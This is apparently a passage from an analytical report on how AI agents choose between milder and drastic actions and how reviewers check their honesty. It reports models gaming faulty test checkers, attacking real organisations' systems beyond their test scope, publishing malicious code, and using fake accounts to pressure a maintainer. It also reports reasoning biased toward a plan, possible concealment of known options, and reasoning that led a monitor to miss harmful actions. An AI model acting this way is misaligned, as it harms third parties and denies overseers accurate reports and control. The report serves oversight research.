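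Agents misbehave less when they have an obvious alternative. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty automatic checkers, which could reject a correct solution. The models could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the tests, and did so in 23.6% of runs. When they had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, the rate fell to 15.0%. A written policy against cheating reduced it to 9.7%, and the tool and the policy together reduced it to 5.3%. In an earlier experiment by Gomez, where models could resort to blackmail, a more serious kind of misconduct, a reporting channel cut harmful acts from 38.73% to 1.21%.

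The models in the programming study could always have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers. Their visible reasoning or code comments included a concern about the checker or test data in 44.3% of runs, but their answers included one in only 11.8%. The models often detected the problem without treating a report as an option. A company can make this omission less likely by telling its agent exactly whom to contact and how.

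The experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being urged to use it, because the instructions described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests". It used only nine problems, and the results varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often when given only the tool or only the policy than when given neither.

An agent that has a few minutes could also get a second model to add to its list. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), agents playing a strategy game scored 2.36 points higher when they chose from a set that included another model's plans than when they chose only from their own, including plans they had reviewed themselves. In one game, the second model identified that the agent had treated a possible loss as certain, and its advice saved two cities. In another, a second model recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against a threat that never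 materialized. A second model may therefore suggest unnecessary measures as well as milder ones, and its suggestions need the same scrutiny as the agent's own.

### The objection that no list is complete

Someone can always think of another milder option afterwards, especially a reviewer with more time than the agent had. No agent can meet the requirement if a single missing option makes an overstep unjustified, but ignoring missing options would let an agent leave out whatever it likes.

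Courts avoid both results by asking whether the search for alternatives was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit (2016) repeated its view that investigators "need not exhaust every conceivable alternative" before getting a wiretap. It held that they could show necessity without having searched the suspects' rubbish or used pen registers. In another ruling, the court accepted that some boilerplate does not invalidate an application. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly did not require Robert Latimer's act to be the last resort imaginable.

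What counts as a reasonable search for milder options should depend on the time and information the agent has, as it did for Roger Pleau outside the locked building. The search should also be longer when the act is harder to undo. A minute may be enough before an agent blocks traffic between two servers, but before deleting something it should keep looking for as long as the emergency allows.

One reason to prefer reversible steps is that the agent's list may be missing an option. If the night agent disconnects a server and an engineer then thinks of something better, the company has lost only some time. The PocketOS agent's mistake would have done very little damage if the deletion could have been undone within 48 hours.

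An agent held to a standard of reasonableness can still overlook an option it is biased against. The list's fixed order makes this harder, because skipping "ask someone else" leaves a visible gap. A reviewer can ask why that line is empty, which is much easier than imagining everything the agent might have done. A separate check is needed to determine whether the agent filled in the other lines truthfully.

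## Checking whether the agent's list is honest

An agent can fill in every line of its list and still mislead the reviewer. Suppose the night agent disconnects a server without calling the second engineer, whose number is in the staff directory. It may have overlooked her. It may have thought of her but persuaded itself that she would be asleep, although she had answered a page twenty minutes earlier. That would be biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence selectively to favour an action the model is already inclined to take. Or it may have known she was awake and left her off the list because she might have told it to wait, which would be concealment.

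A reviewer can expose an oversight by finding an option missing from the agent's list. To detect biased reasoning, the reviewer has to test the agent's stated reasons, and to prove concealment, they need evidence of what the agent knew.

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's examination of its own Claude models after they broke into real organisations' systems. The models were trying to finish an exercise, not avert a harm, and their milder options were to stop or to report that the exercise wasn't working. But each had to use evidence it had gathered itself to judge whether its next step was acceptable, as an agent does when it rejects a milder option.

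### The incidents and Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and gave only a preliminary account of a fourth, in which the model tried to stop. All took place in tests where a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's simulated network. The models were told there was no internet access and were given no limits on where to look, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet.

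Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model went looking for its target after the test environment shut the target down. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped after recognizing a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, attacked it, and downloaded and altered user records.

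Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), relied heavily on what the models said they believed. It stated that Mythos 5 believed the repository was part of the simulation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment issues in the incidents. The September assessment withdrew the earlier claims about belief, and Anthropic wrote that it should not have made them "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

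The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies the supply chain for such tests as the main problem, since one outside partner built all of them. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they misread what they found there.

A reviewer checking an agent's list is in much the same position as Anthropic was in July. The agent has supplied a plausible explanation, and the reviewer may be under pressure to close the case quickly.

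### How Anthropic investigated

The researchers began by reading the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. This text doesn't include everything that influences a model, so a thought's absence from it is only weak evidence that the thought had no influence.

They also cut a transcript off at some point, inserted a follow-up question from a human, such as whether the model's actions might affect real people, and recorded the model's answers. The wording of the question affected the answers a good deal. "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a direct question about the internet.

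The researchers edited transcripts and ran the model again from the edited point to find out what an action depended on. For example, they might add a sign that a system was real, then have another model grade whether the harmful action still followed. This method doesn't require the model to describe itself accurately. But a Claude model had to invent the results of any further actions, and those results may not have been realistic. The re-run model also continued from a transcript that still contained any earlier misconduct.

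Finally, the researchers examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool translates activations into a paragraph of English, and another measures how closely they resemble those that usually precede a given word. The first tool's output can include fabricated details and the second only scores single words, so Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful but hard to interpret.

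Other models did most of the grading, and nobody could check every grade. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

### Options the agent overlooks

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but when the researchers replayed key moments, its reasoning mentioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of runs. When asked whether it was authorized, the model answered yes 75% of the time. But when asked who had authorized it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission, so it was evidently able to answer correctly when the question was specific.

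Re-runs with edited transcripts supported the same conclusion. With the unedited transcript, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a record that showed the company was an established business made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero. Oversights of this kind may be easy to fix, since the model mostly respected the limit once the transcript stated it.

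The research model's behaviour also depended on whether it had a clear option to quit. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every re-run within four turns of finding its target gone. From the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of re-runs.

An agent may also miss an option because looking for it takes effort. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. When inspection was free and created no obligations, all four inspected every time. When it cost 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, inspection fell to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model. The models' explanations were nearly all about costs and benefits, and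 none of the explanations for skipping the evidence expressed a wish not to know. (The coding rules favoured the cost-benefit label, so this doesn't rule out other motives.)

### Evidence read to fit the plan

Biased reasoning was clearest in Mythos 5 and the research model. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence as pointing to a real system only three times in its reasoning, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and ignored the question in the other 27%.

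This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the model during its task. The model's instructions also gave it a fair reason to expect a simulation, and the copies hadn't seen those instructions.

The research model is a better comparison because it spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) deliberating over whether the internet was real. A fresh copy interpreted 66% of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had interpreted only 31% of it that way. The instructions might still explain some of the gap. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so telling an agent to think again is a poor check on its reasoning.

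Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm less often as it went on. Shortly after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when Mythos 5 published the software, around action 1,400. Over the same period, it saw more and more evidence that the internet was real.

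Even when the model acknowledged that a system might be real, its actions hardly changed. When it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of re-runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of them, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the transcript stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, but this seems to have affected its actions much less than its reasoning suggested.

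Anthropic suspects that the model carried on largely because it had already started. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A company should therefore have its software repeat the limits immediately before any drastic act, since an instruction given at the start of a shift may have little effect hours later.

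### Options the agent knows about and leaves out

Concealment is the hardest failure to establish, because the reviewer has to show that the agent knew about the omitted option. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model suppresses concerns when communicating with people. A more innocent explanation is that the word "private" prompted the model to speculate, since other changes in wording also affected the answers. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't rely on one answer to one wording of a question.

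The model's answers also changed under pressure. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged. At least one of those estimates misstated what the model believed, but we can't tell which from the exchange.

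The activations provide weak support for concealment. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool that describes activations in English suggested that the environment was real. For the follow-up answers, the tool produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But an answer arguing that everything is simulated is a justification for continuing, so the tool may just have described the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

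According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, although no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. This is stronger evidence than the private notes, because the model's answers contradicted its behaviour. It still doesn't prove concealment, because the question may have prompted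 a thought the model wouldn't otherwise have had.

Gomez's programming experiment provides the clearest evidence that models leave out what they know. The models' reasoning or code comments mentioned the faulty checker far more often than their submitted answers did. A reviewer can look for similar omissions by comparing the agent's reasoning with its list.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

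Some companies use a second model, called a monitor, to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In the research model's incident, however, the monitor would have missed the harm without the reasoning. It caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and it flagged nothing in the record of commands and results. A company should therefore run its monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the cases where the two runs disagree.

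Researchers had already seen this problem in smaller systems. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that a small monitor correctly flagged some answers as breaking a rule when it saw only the answer, but passed them when it also saw the model's reasoning. Such cases became more common as training made the models' reasoning more motivated. A larger monitor may be harder to mislead, but running one on everything costs too much. Sending it only the cases the small monitor is unsure about doesn't solve the problem, because the small monitor is confident in the answers it wrongly passes after reading the reasoning.

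### How closely written reasoning matches what drives an answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Writing may help the model compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words. Davies and Bearman recommend a separate test for each, since no single test detects all three.

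One common test plants a hint in a question and checks whether a model that used the hint says so. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed the hint in only 1–20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Because the two studies cover different models, the higher figures don't show that reasoning has become more faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites evidence that a standard form of training that rewards only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy.

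Tafveez tested stated reasons more directly by changing one detail of a scenario and running it again. Presenting safety evidence as a named report instead of scattered records reversed 48% to 80% of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but the change appeared in only 20% to 68% of the new explanations. When the stated probability of a problem rose, the increase appeared in at least 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations, but the model changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez picked cases where each change could plausibly matter, so these figures don't show how often explanations go wrong in general. They do show that an agent can cite a reason that had little effect on its decision and omit one that had a large effect.

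Reading the reasoning may also be getting less useful. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI also found Astra much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. But Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models. None of the three developers publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

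### Three checks for a reviewer

An agent's explanation may be wrong even when it is sincere, so a reviewer needs checks that don't depend on it. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations, but it can run the following checks if it keeps complete logs.

The reviewer can ask a separate copy of the model to list the options before telling it which one the agent chose. The copy gets the alert, the mandate, the tools and the logs up to the minute before the act, but not the agent's reasoning or list. The reviewer should write the statement of harm from the logs, without naming a remedy. Showing a copy each piece of evidence on its own, as Anthropic did, also helps. If the agent wrote that nobody was available, a copy can judge whether two unanswered pages to one engineer support that claim.

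If five of the copy's six lists include calling the second engineer, that is good evidence that the agent could have thought of her. If only one does, the omission is more forgivable, since the copy had a direct question to answer and no emergency to handle. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same options, so the reviewer should also get lists from another developer's model and, in a serious case, from an experienced engineer.

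To test a stated reason, the reviewer can change one fact and re-run the agent from just before its decision. The re-run must take place in a simulation with no access to live systems. Suppose the agent wrote that it ruled out calling the second engineer because the directory listed her as off duty. The reviewer runs the scenario 20 times with the original entry and 20 times with an entry showing her on duty. If the agent disconnects the server without calling her in 19 of 20 runs either way, her duty status probably had little effect on its decision.

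A reviewer can use the same method to test for pressures the agent didn't mention. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) treats an answer as motivated by a hint if the model would probably have answered differently without it. The reviewer could therefore delete a manager's message saying the database must not go down and see whether the agent then makes the call.

A reviewer needs more than one re-run. In July, Anthropic drew some optimism from the research model having stopped on its own. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. At that rate, a reviewer who replayed it 20 times would see no such stops about a third of the time, so rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect.

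The simplest check is to compare the list with the tools, permissions and contacts the agent had. If the agent could end an employee's session but listed only disabling the account, the list is incomplete. Every entry should also name a specific tool, person or action, so an entry like "partial measures considered" is useless. In Tafveez's experiment, when models chose to fix a problem partially, most explanations from three of the four didn't specify the fix. The reviewer should then search the agent's reasoning for options missing from the list.

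| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy writes the list | A model with the same information could have found the option | Why the agent left it out, or which options every copy misses |
| Change one fact and re-run | Whether the agent's choice tends to depend on the reason it gave | What caused the original act, or whether another reason would have led to the same choice |
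| Compare the list with the tools, contacts and reasoning | An available option is missing, and sometimes that the agent had considered it | Whether the option would have worked, or what the agent knew but never wrote down |

Of these checks, only comparing the list with the agent's reasoning can provide direct evidence of concealment, and it works only if the reviewer can see the full text. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw, unsummarized reasoning. If the agent writes in its reasoning that "the second engineer is probably awake" but omits her from its list, the company has evidence of concealment, which is more serious than an incomplete list. But an agent could hide the same knowledge and still pass the check if it never wrote it down.

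### Whether an agent can list milder options honestly

Models can often list and assess milder options accurately when someone asks a specific question before they have committed to a plan. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 mostly recognized the signs of a real system, and Opus 4.7 gave the right answer about its authority when asked where it came from. But a list that an agent writes alone, mid-task, to justify an act it already favours is weak evidence that nothing milder was available, even if the agent is sincere. Mythos 5 wrote hundreds of statements that supported the wrong conclusion, apparently without intending to deceive.

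Newer models committed severely harmful acts less often in Anthropic's replication of the incidents. Mythos 5 committed at least one in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The software running the test actively tried to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which makes their behaviour harder to judge than Mythos 5's on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

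Training seems to account for some of the improvement. On Anthropic's 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and a version trained with more alignment exercises averaged about 2.8. Some exercises of this kind give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic dropped the early versions from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it thought they might make the model lazy, and now considers dropping them a mistake.

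It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real emergency. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realize someone is testing them. If they are reacting to the test, their lists may be less honest during a real attack than in an evaluation. The reviewer's re-runs have the same weakness, since an agent may notice that the record has been edited.

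To avoid relying entirely on the agent that wants to act, a company can have its software request a list from a separate copy of the agent. The copy needs very little time to write one, so the software can do this before any overstep that can wait even a minute. If the copy suggests calling the second engineer, the night agent should call her or record a specific reason for not doing so before it touches the server.

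## Ranking the options and weighing them against the harm

An agent with a complete and honest list of options still has to work out which one is mildest and whether that one would do enough. Taking a backup is obviously milder than cutting the whole company off from its network, but locking one employee out for the night is harder to compare with slowing the website for every customer.

### What makes an option drastic

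An action is more drastic if:

1. it is hard to undo
2. it affects many systems or people, or lasts a long time
3. it harms people other than the principal
4. it uses authority that the principal has not given
5. the agent hides it from the principal

Reversibility has received the most attention. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that do damage the agent can only make up for by using more resources, and those that are permanent. Once the agent has taken an action, a better model or plan can't reduce the resources needed to undo it. The night agent could reconnect a server in a minute, but customers who gave up on their orders in the meantime may not return. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a five-class scale, warns that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates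 for it, so it does not use reversibility as a substitute for severity or authorization.

It isn't always clear where an action belongs on such a scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action, listing blocking a payment card as partially reversible and altering permissions as irreversible. Suspending an employee's account is a bit like both.

The second and third features are easy to confuse. Shutting down a hundred test machines has a wide reach but may harm nobody outside the company. Emailing one customer's file to a stranger harms someone who never agreed to the risk, even though the reach is narrow. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, checks whether the effect stays within the user's own files and accounts or reaches another party. It also checks whether the action gives anyone standing access,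 which is one way its effects can last a long time.

Agents can learn to take absent people into account, though this makes them somewhat less useful. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents did favours for one another that could break the work of a team that wasn't involved. Penalising the agents for harming that team cut the share of these trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also did fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

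Secrecy differs from the other features because the agent can nearly always remove it without giving anything up. If the night agent blocks traffic between two servers, it can also post a message saying so, so that an engineer can reverse the decision. A secret option therefore almost always has a milder version, which is the same act done openly. The main exception is when the intruder can read the message, and even then the agent may be able to phone someone.

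### When the features conflict

The following table compares five things the night agent could do, assuming that it reports each of them.

| Option | Can someone undo it? | Who bears the effects? | Is it an overstep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page staff and wait | There is nothing to undo | The people it wakes | No |
| Also take a backup | Yes, by deleting the copy | Almost nobody | No |
| Suspend one account | Yes, apart from lost working time | One employee | Yes |
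| Cut the network | Yes, apart from lost business | All staff and many customers | Yes |
| Wipe the infected server | No, unless there is a good backup | The users of that server | Yes |

The first four options are in order from mildest to most drastic. Suspending an account is milder than cutting the network because it is at least as easy to undo and affects far fewer people. Wiping the server is harder to undo than cutting the network but affects fewer people, so neither is milder overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared.

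An agent could rank the options by adding up scores for each feature, but the ranking would depend on the weights, and an agent that favours one option can usually find weights that support it. When one plan needs access to sensitive local data and another sends data to an outside service, neither is better under every policy, so Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, would have the system return both and state the trade-off.

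That works if someone is there to choose. If nobody answers, the company needs to have settled the order beforehand, and a reasonable default is to put reversibility first. If the alarm was false, cutting the network is an expensive mistake, but the company can reconnect it. It can't recover a customer database if the agent wiped the only copy.

An option within the agent's mandate can still be harmful. The night agent is allowed to restart services, so it could restart the payment service and interrupt hundreds of purchases without exceeding its authority. Suspending an unused account would exceed its authority but might inconvenience nobody. This is a weakness of ranking options by authority alone. However, the agent doesn't have to choose between these two options, because it can also wait.

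### An early attempt to measure side effects

Before language models could use tools, researchers were already trying to measure how drastic an action is. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room loses no reward if it breaks a vase on the way, and its designers can't list everything it shouldn't break.

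*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalized the program for making situations unreachable. In its simplest form the penalty applied only to irreversible changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized the idea as attainable utility preservation. Their method gives the program a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

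penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how much reward the program could expect from then on if it pursued extra goal i. The program's adjusted reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the original reward, λ sets how cautious the program is, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), or how well it could pursue all the extra goals after doing nothing.

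Suppose two extra goals are worth 10 and 6 if the program does nothing, and an action lowers the first to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the action reduces the program's reward by about 0.25. The program would still take the action for a reward of 1 but not for a reward of 0.2.

Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a program had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. As few as five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, probably because the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. But when λ was above 1, the program never reached its goal. A version that did not plan ahead also failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came too late for the penalty to count. Turner, Ratzlaff and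 Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later got good results in larger worlds with a single random goal.

The formula would give odd results for the night agent. It penalizes increases in ability as well as decreases, so that a program gains nothing by dodging a shutdown. But stopping ransomware also leaves the agent able to do far more than if it had done nothing, so the formula counts a successful rescue as a large side effect. Locking an employee's account might add little to the penalty, because the formula measures what the agent can still do, and the lock might barely change that.

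In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three further limits of the method. It needs Q-values for every extra goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their successor method replaces the Q-values with scores from other models that review the action.

### Comparing plans by the authority they need

For agents built on language models, some researchers now measure authority instead of side effects. It is easier to find out which permissions a plan uses than to predict everything it will change.

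In the design for elastic least privilege by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent pays for extra authority for every minute it holds it. The rate is

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight w reflects a permission's power, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). The factor h starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted text and private data while being able to send data out. The agent may not hold the forbidden combination itself, however large its budget.

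In one worked example, an agent has to fix a program that fails to build. One plan is to read the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then add write access for six minutes at 14 units a minute, for a total of 93 units. Another is to ask for both permissions at the start and hold them for 20 minutes, for a total of 240. Both plans would fix the program, but the agent can see that the first needs less authority.

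Parkinson and colleagues point out that an action's weight doesn't estimate the loss it could cause. Suspending one account and cutting off the whole network would probably both count as administering, with the same weight of 9, although cutting off the network could do vastly more damage. An agent can use the weights to choose between reading and writing, but not to judge whether an overstep is proportionate.

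Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe authority by its effects, such as disclosing a certain file to a certain person, instead of by the tools an agent may use. In their example, an assistant preparing an expense summary could process the receipts on the user's own device or send them to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan might be essential to that plan, but the task doesn't need them because the first plan would also work. The system should therefore offer the local plan first and present the other as a request for more authority. Checking only whether a plan uses as few permissions as it can wouldn't reveal that another plan needs less authority. Similarly, an agent that never lists a backup among its options will conclude that it has to overstep.

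Comparing sets of effects gives a partial order, in which one plan is milder than another if its effects are a subset of the other's. Whether two plans can be ranked depends on how their effects are described. "Suspend Maria's account" isn't part of "cut the network", so those descriptions give no ranking. Listing who loses access under each plan shows that suspending Maria's account is milder, because cutting the network locks out Maria and others.

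Wei and Xiong also propose an index of excess authority. It divides the number of granted effects that the task didn't need by the number of effects granted or needed. An agent that is granted four effects and needs only one of them would score 0.75. The index counts every effect equally, so an unneeded power to read a log raises the score as much as an unneeded power to delete a database. They partly address this problem by separately requiring fresh human approval for irreversible effects. They have not measured how the system performs in operation.

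There is better evidence on whether agents respond to such information. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. All six tools could do the job, but three were more powerful than necessary. Six of the models used a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones in over 30% of tasks. This was more common after failures. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, did so after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The failures were temporary errors that gave no indication of whether the weaker tools could work. An unanswered page is a similar failure, and an agent may give it too much weight.

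Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labeled each tool in these tasks with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of eight models, the rate of premature escalation fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of that drop came from the model trying all the weaker tools once and then using a powerful one anyway. It finished only 21.5% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry before escalating, it finished 51.1% without one. So an agent needs instructions for using the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

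In the experiment, a model labeled the tools by type of privilege and scored how drastic they were, and an independent person did the same for 150 of them. The two chose the same type of privilege 82% of the time, and 88% of their scores were within two points of each other. That is enough agreement to separate mild tools from drastic ones, but not to rank similar ones.

### The night-server case in numbers

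Suppose an attack is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks that the night agent's detector makes. The detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 2% of the checks where there is no attack. In 100,000 checks, it would catch 95 of 100 attacks and give 1,998 false alarms. Only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms would be real.

The chance that an alarm is real is much lower than the detector's 95%. Attacks are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

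An unchecked attack would cost the company $2,000,000. An option's expected loss, which is its average cost over many alarms like this one, is

chance of a real attack × $2,000,000 × share of the loss not prevented + cost of the option

The agent has four options. (It should also consider combining them, but the example leaves that out to keep the sums short.)

| Option | Overstep? | Loss prevented | Cost of the option | Expected loss, alarm 4.5% likely to be real | Expected loss, 90% likely |
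|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: page staff and wait | No | 50% | $0 | $45,400 | $900,000 |
| B: also take a backup | No | 75% | $1,000 | $23,700 | $451,000 |
| C: suspend an account | Yes | 80% | $5,000 | $23,200 | $365,000 |
| D: cut the network | Yes | 95% | $400,000 | $404,500 | $490,000 |

If the agent leaves the backup off its list of options, suspending the account seems to save $22,200 compared with waiting. With the backup on the list, the saving is about $540, so nearly all of the apparent case for overstepping came from the missing option.

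The $540 is also too small to rely on, because no agent knows the numbers behind it precisely enough. That amount disappears if suspending the account prevents 79.4% of the loss instead of 80%, or if the detector's false alarm rate is 2.3% instead of 2%.

Now suppose the agent has found more evidence, such as a ransom note on one of the servers, and the chance of a real attack is 90%. Suspending the account is now $86,000 better than the backup. Cutting the network prevents the most damage, but it is still $125,000 worse than suspending the account, and would be $95,000 worse even if the attack were certain. The agent should therefore never cut the network on these figures. But if it had listed only waiting and cutting the network as options, cutting the network would have seemed to save $410,000.

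False alarms also make it worth checking again before acting. Suppose the agent can run a second detector that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. A second alarm would raise the chance of an attack from 4.5% to about 69%, while no alarm would lower it to about 0.2%. If the check takes hardly any time, an agent that suspends the account only after a second alarm has an expected loss of about $19,600, which is $3,500 less than if it suspends the account at once. The saving would be smaller if both detectors tended to mistake the same scheduled encryption job for an attack.

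### How effective a milder option must be

The backup prevents 75% of the loss and suspending the account prevents 80%. As in the legal tests, a milder option can be adequate without working quite as well as the drastic one, but whether the backup qualifies depends on how much less effective someone decides it may be.

Zhou and Zhang would have a planner first discard every plan below a chosen quality threshold, then search the rest for one that fits the agent's existing permissions. If the company sets the threshold at preventing 70% of the loss, the backup qualifies and the agent has no reason to exceed its permissions. At 80%, only the two plans that exceed its permissions qualify. At 90%, only cutting the network does, so a manager who asks for 90% protection has ruled out everything milder, perhaps without realizing it.

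Another problem with a fixed percentage is that it gives the same answer whether an attack is unlikely or almost certain. The backup is always five points less effective than suspending the account. When the alarm is probably false, those five points are worth about $4,500, and suspending the account costs $4,000 more than taking the backup. When an attack is 90% certain, they are worth $90,000. It makes more sense to ask how much more harm the milder option is likely to allow, and to require that the overstep prevent considerably more harm than it causes.

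By that standard, a single alarm does not justify suspending the account. The harm is also not really imminent in the sense required, since about 95 of every 100 such alarms involve no attack. If the agent is 90% certain of an attack and has tried to reach everyone who could make the decision, it has a good case for suspending the account.

Measuring adequacy in money is dangerous because large enough stakes make any shortfall look intolerable. If the agent believed that an attack would cost $200 million, the same five points would be worth over $450,000 even after one doubtful alarm. The standard is only as reliable as the estimate of the loss, so the company should supply that estimate itself where it can.

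### Why expected cost doesn't settle the matter

There are several reasons why the night agent should not simply choose the option with the lowest expected loss, even if the company would want that on average. Under that rule, the agent would suspend the account after a single alarm to save $540.

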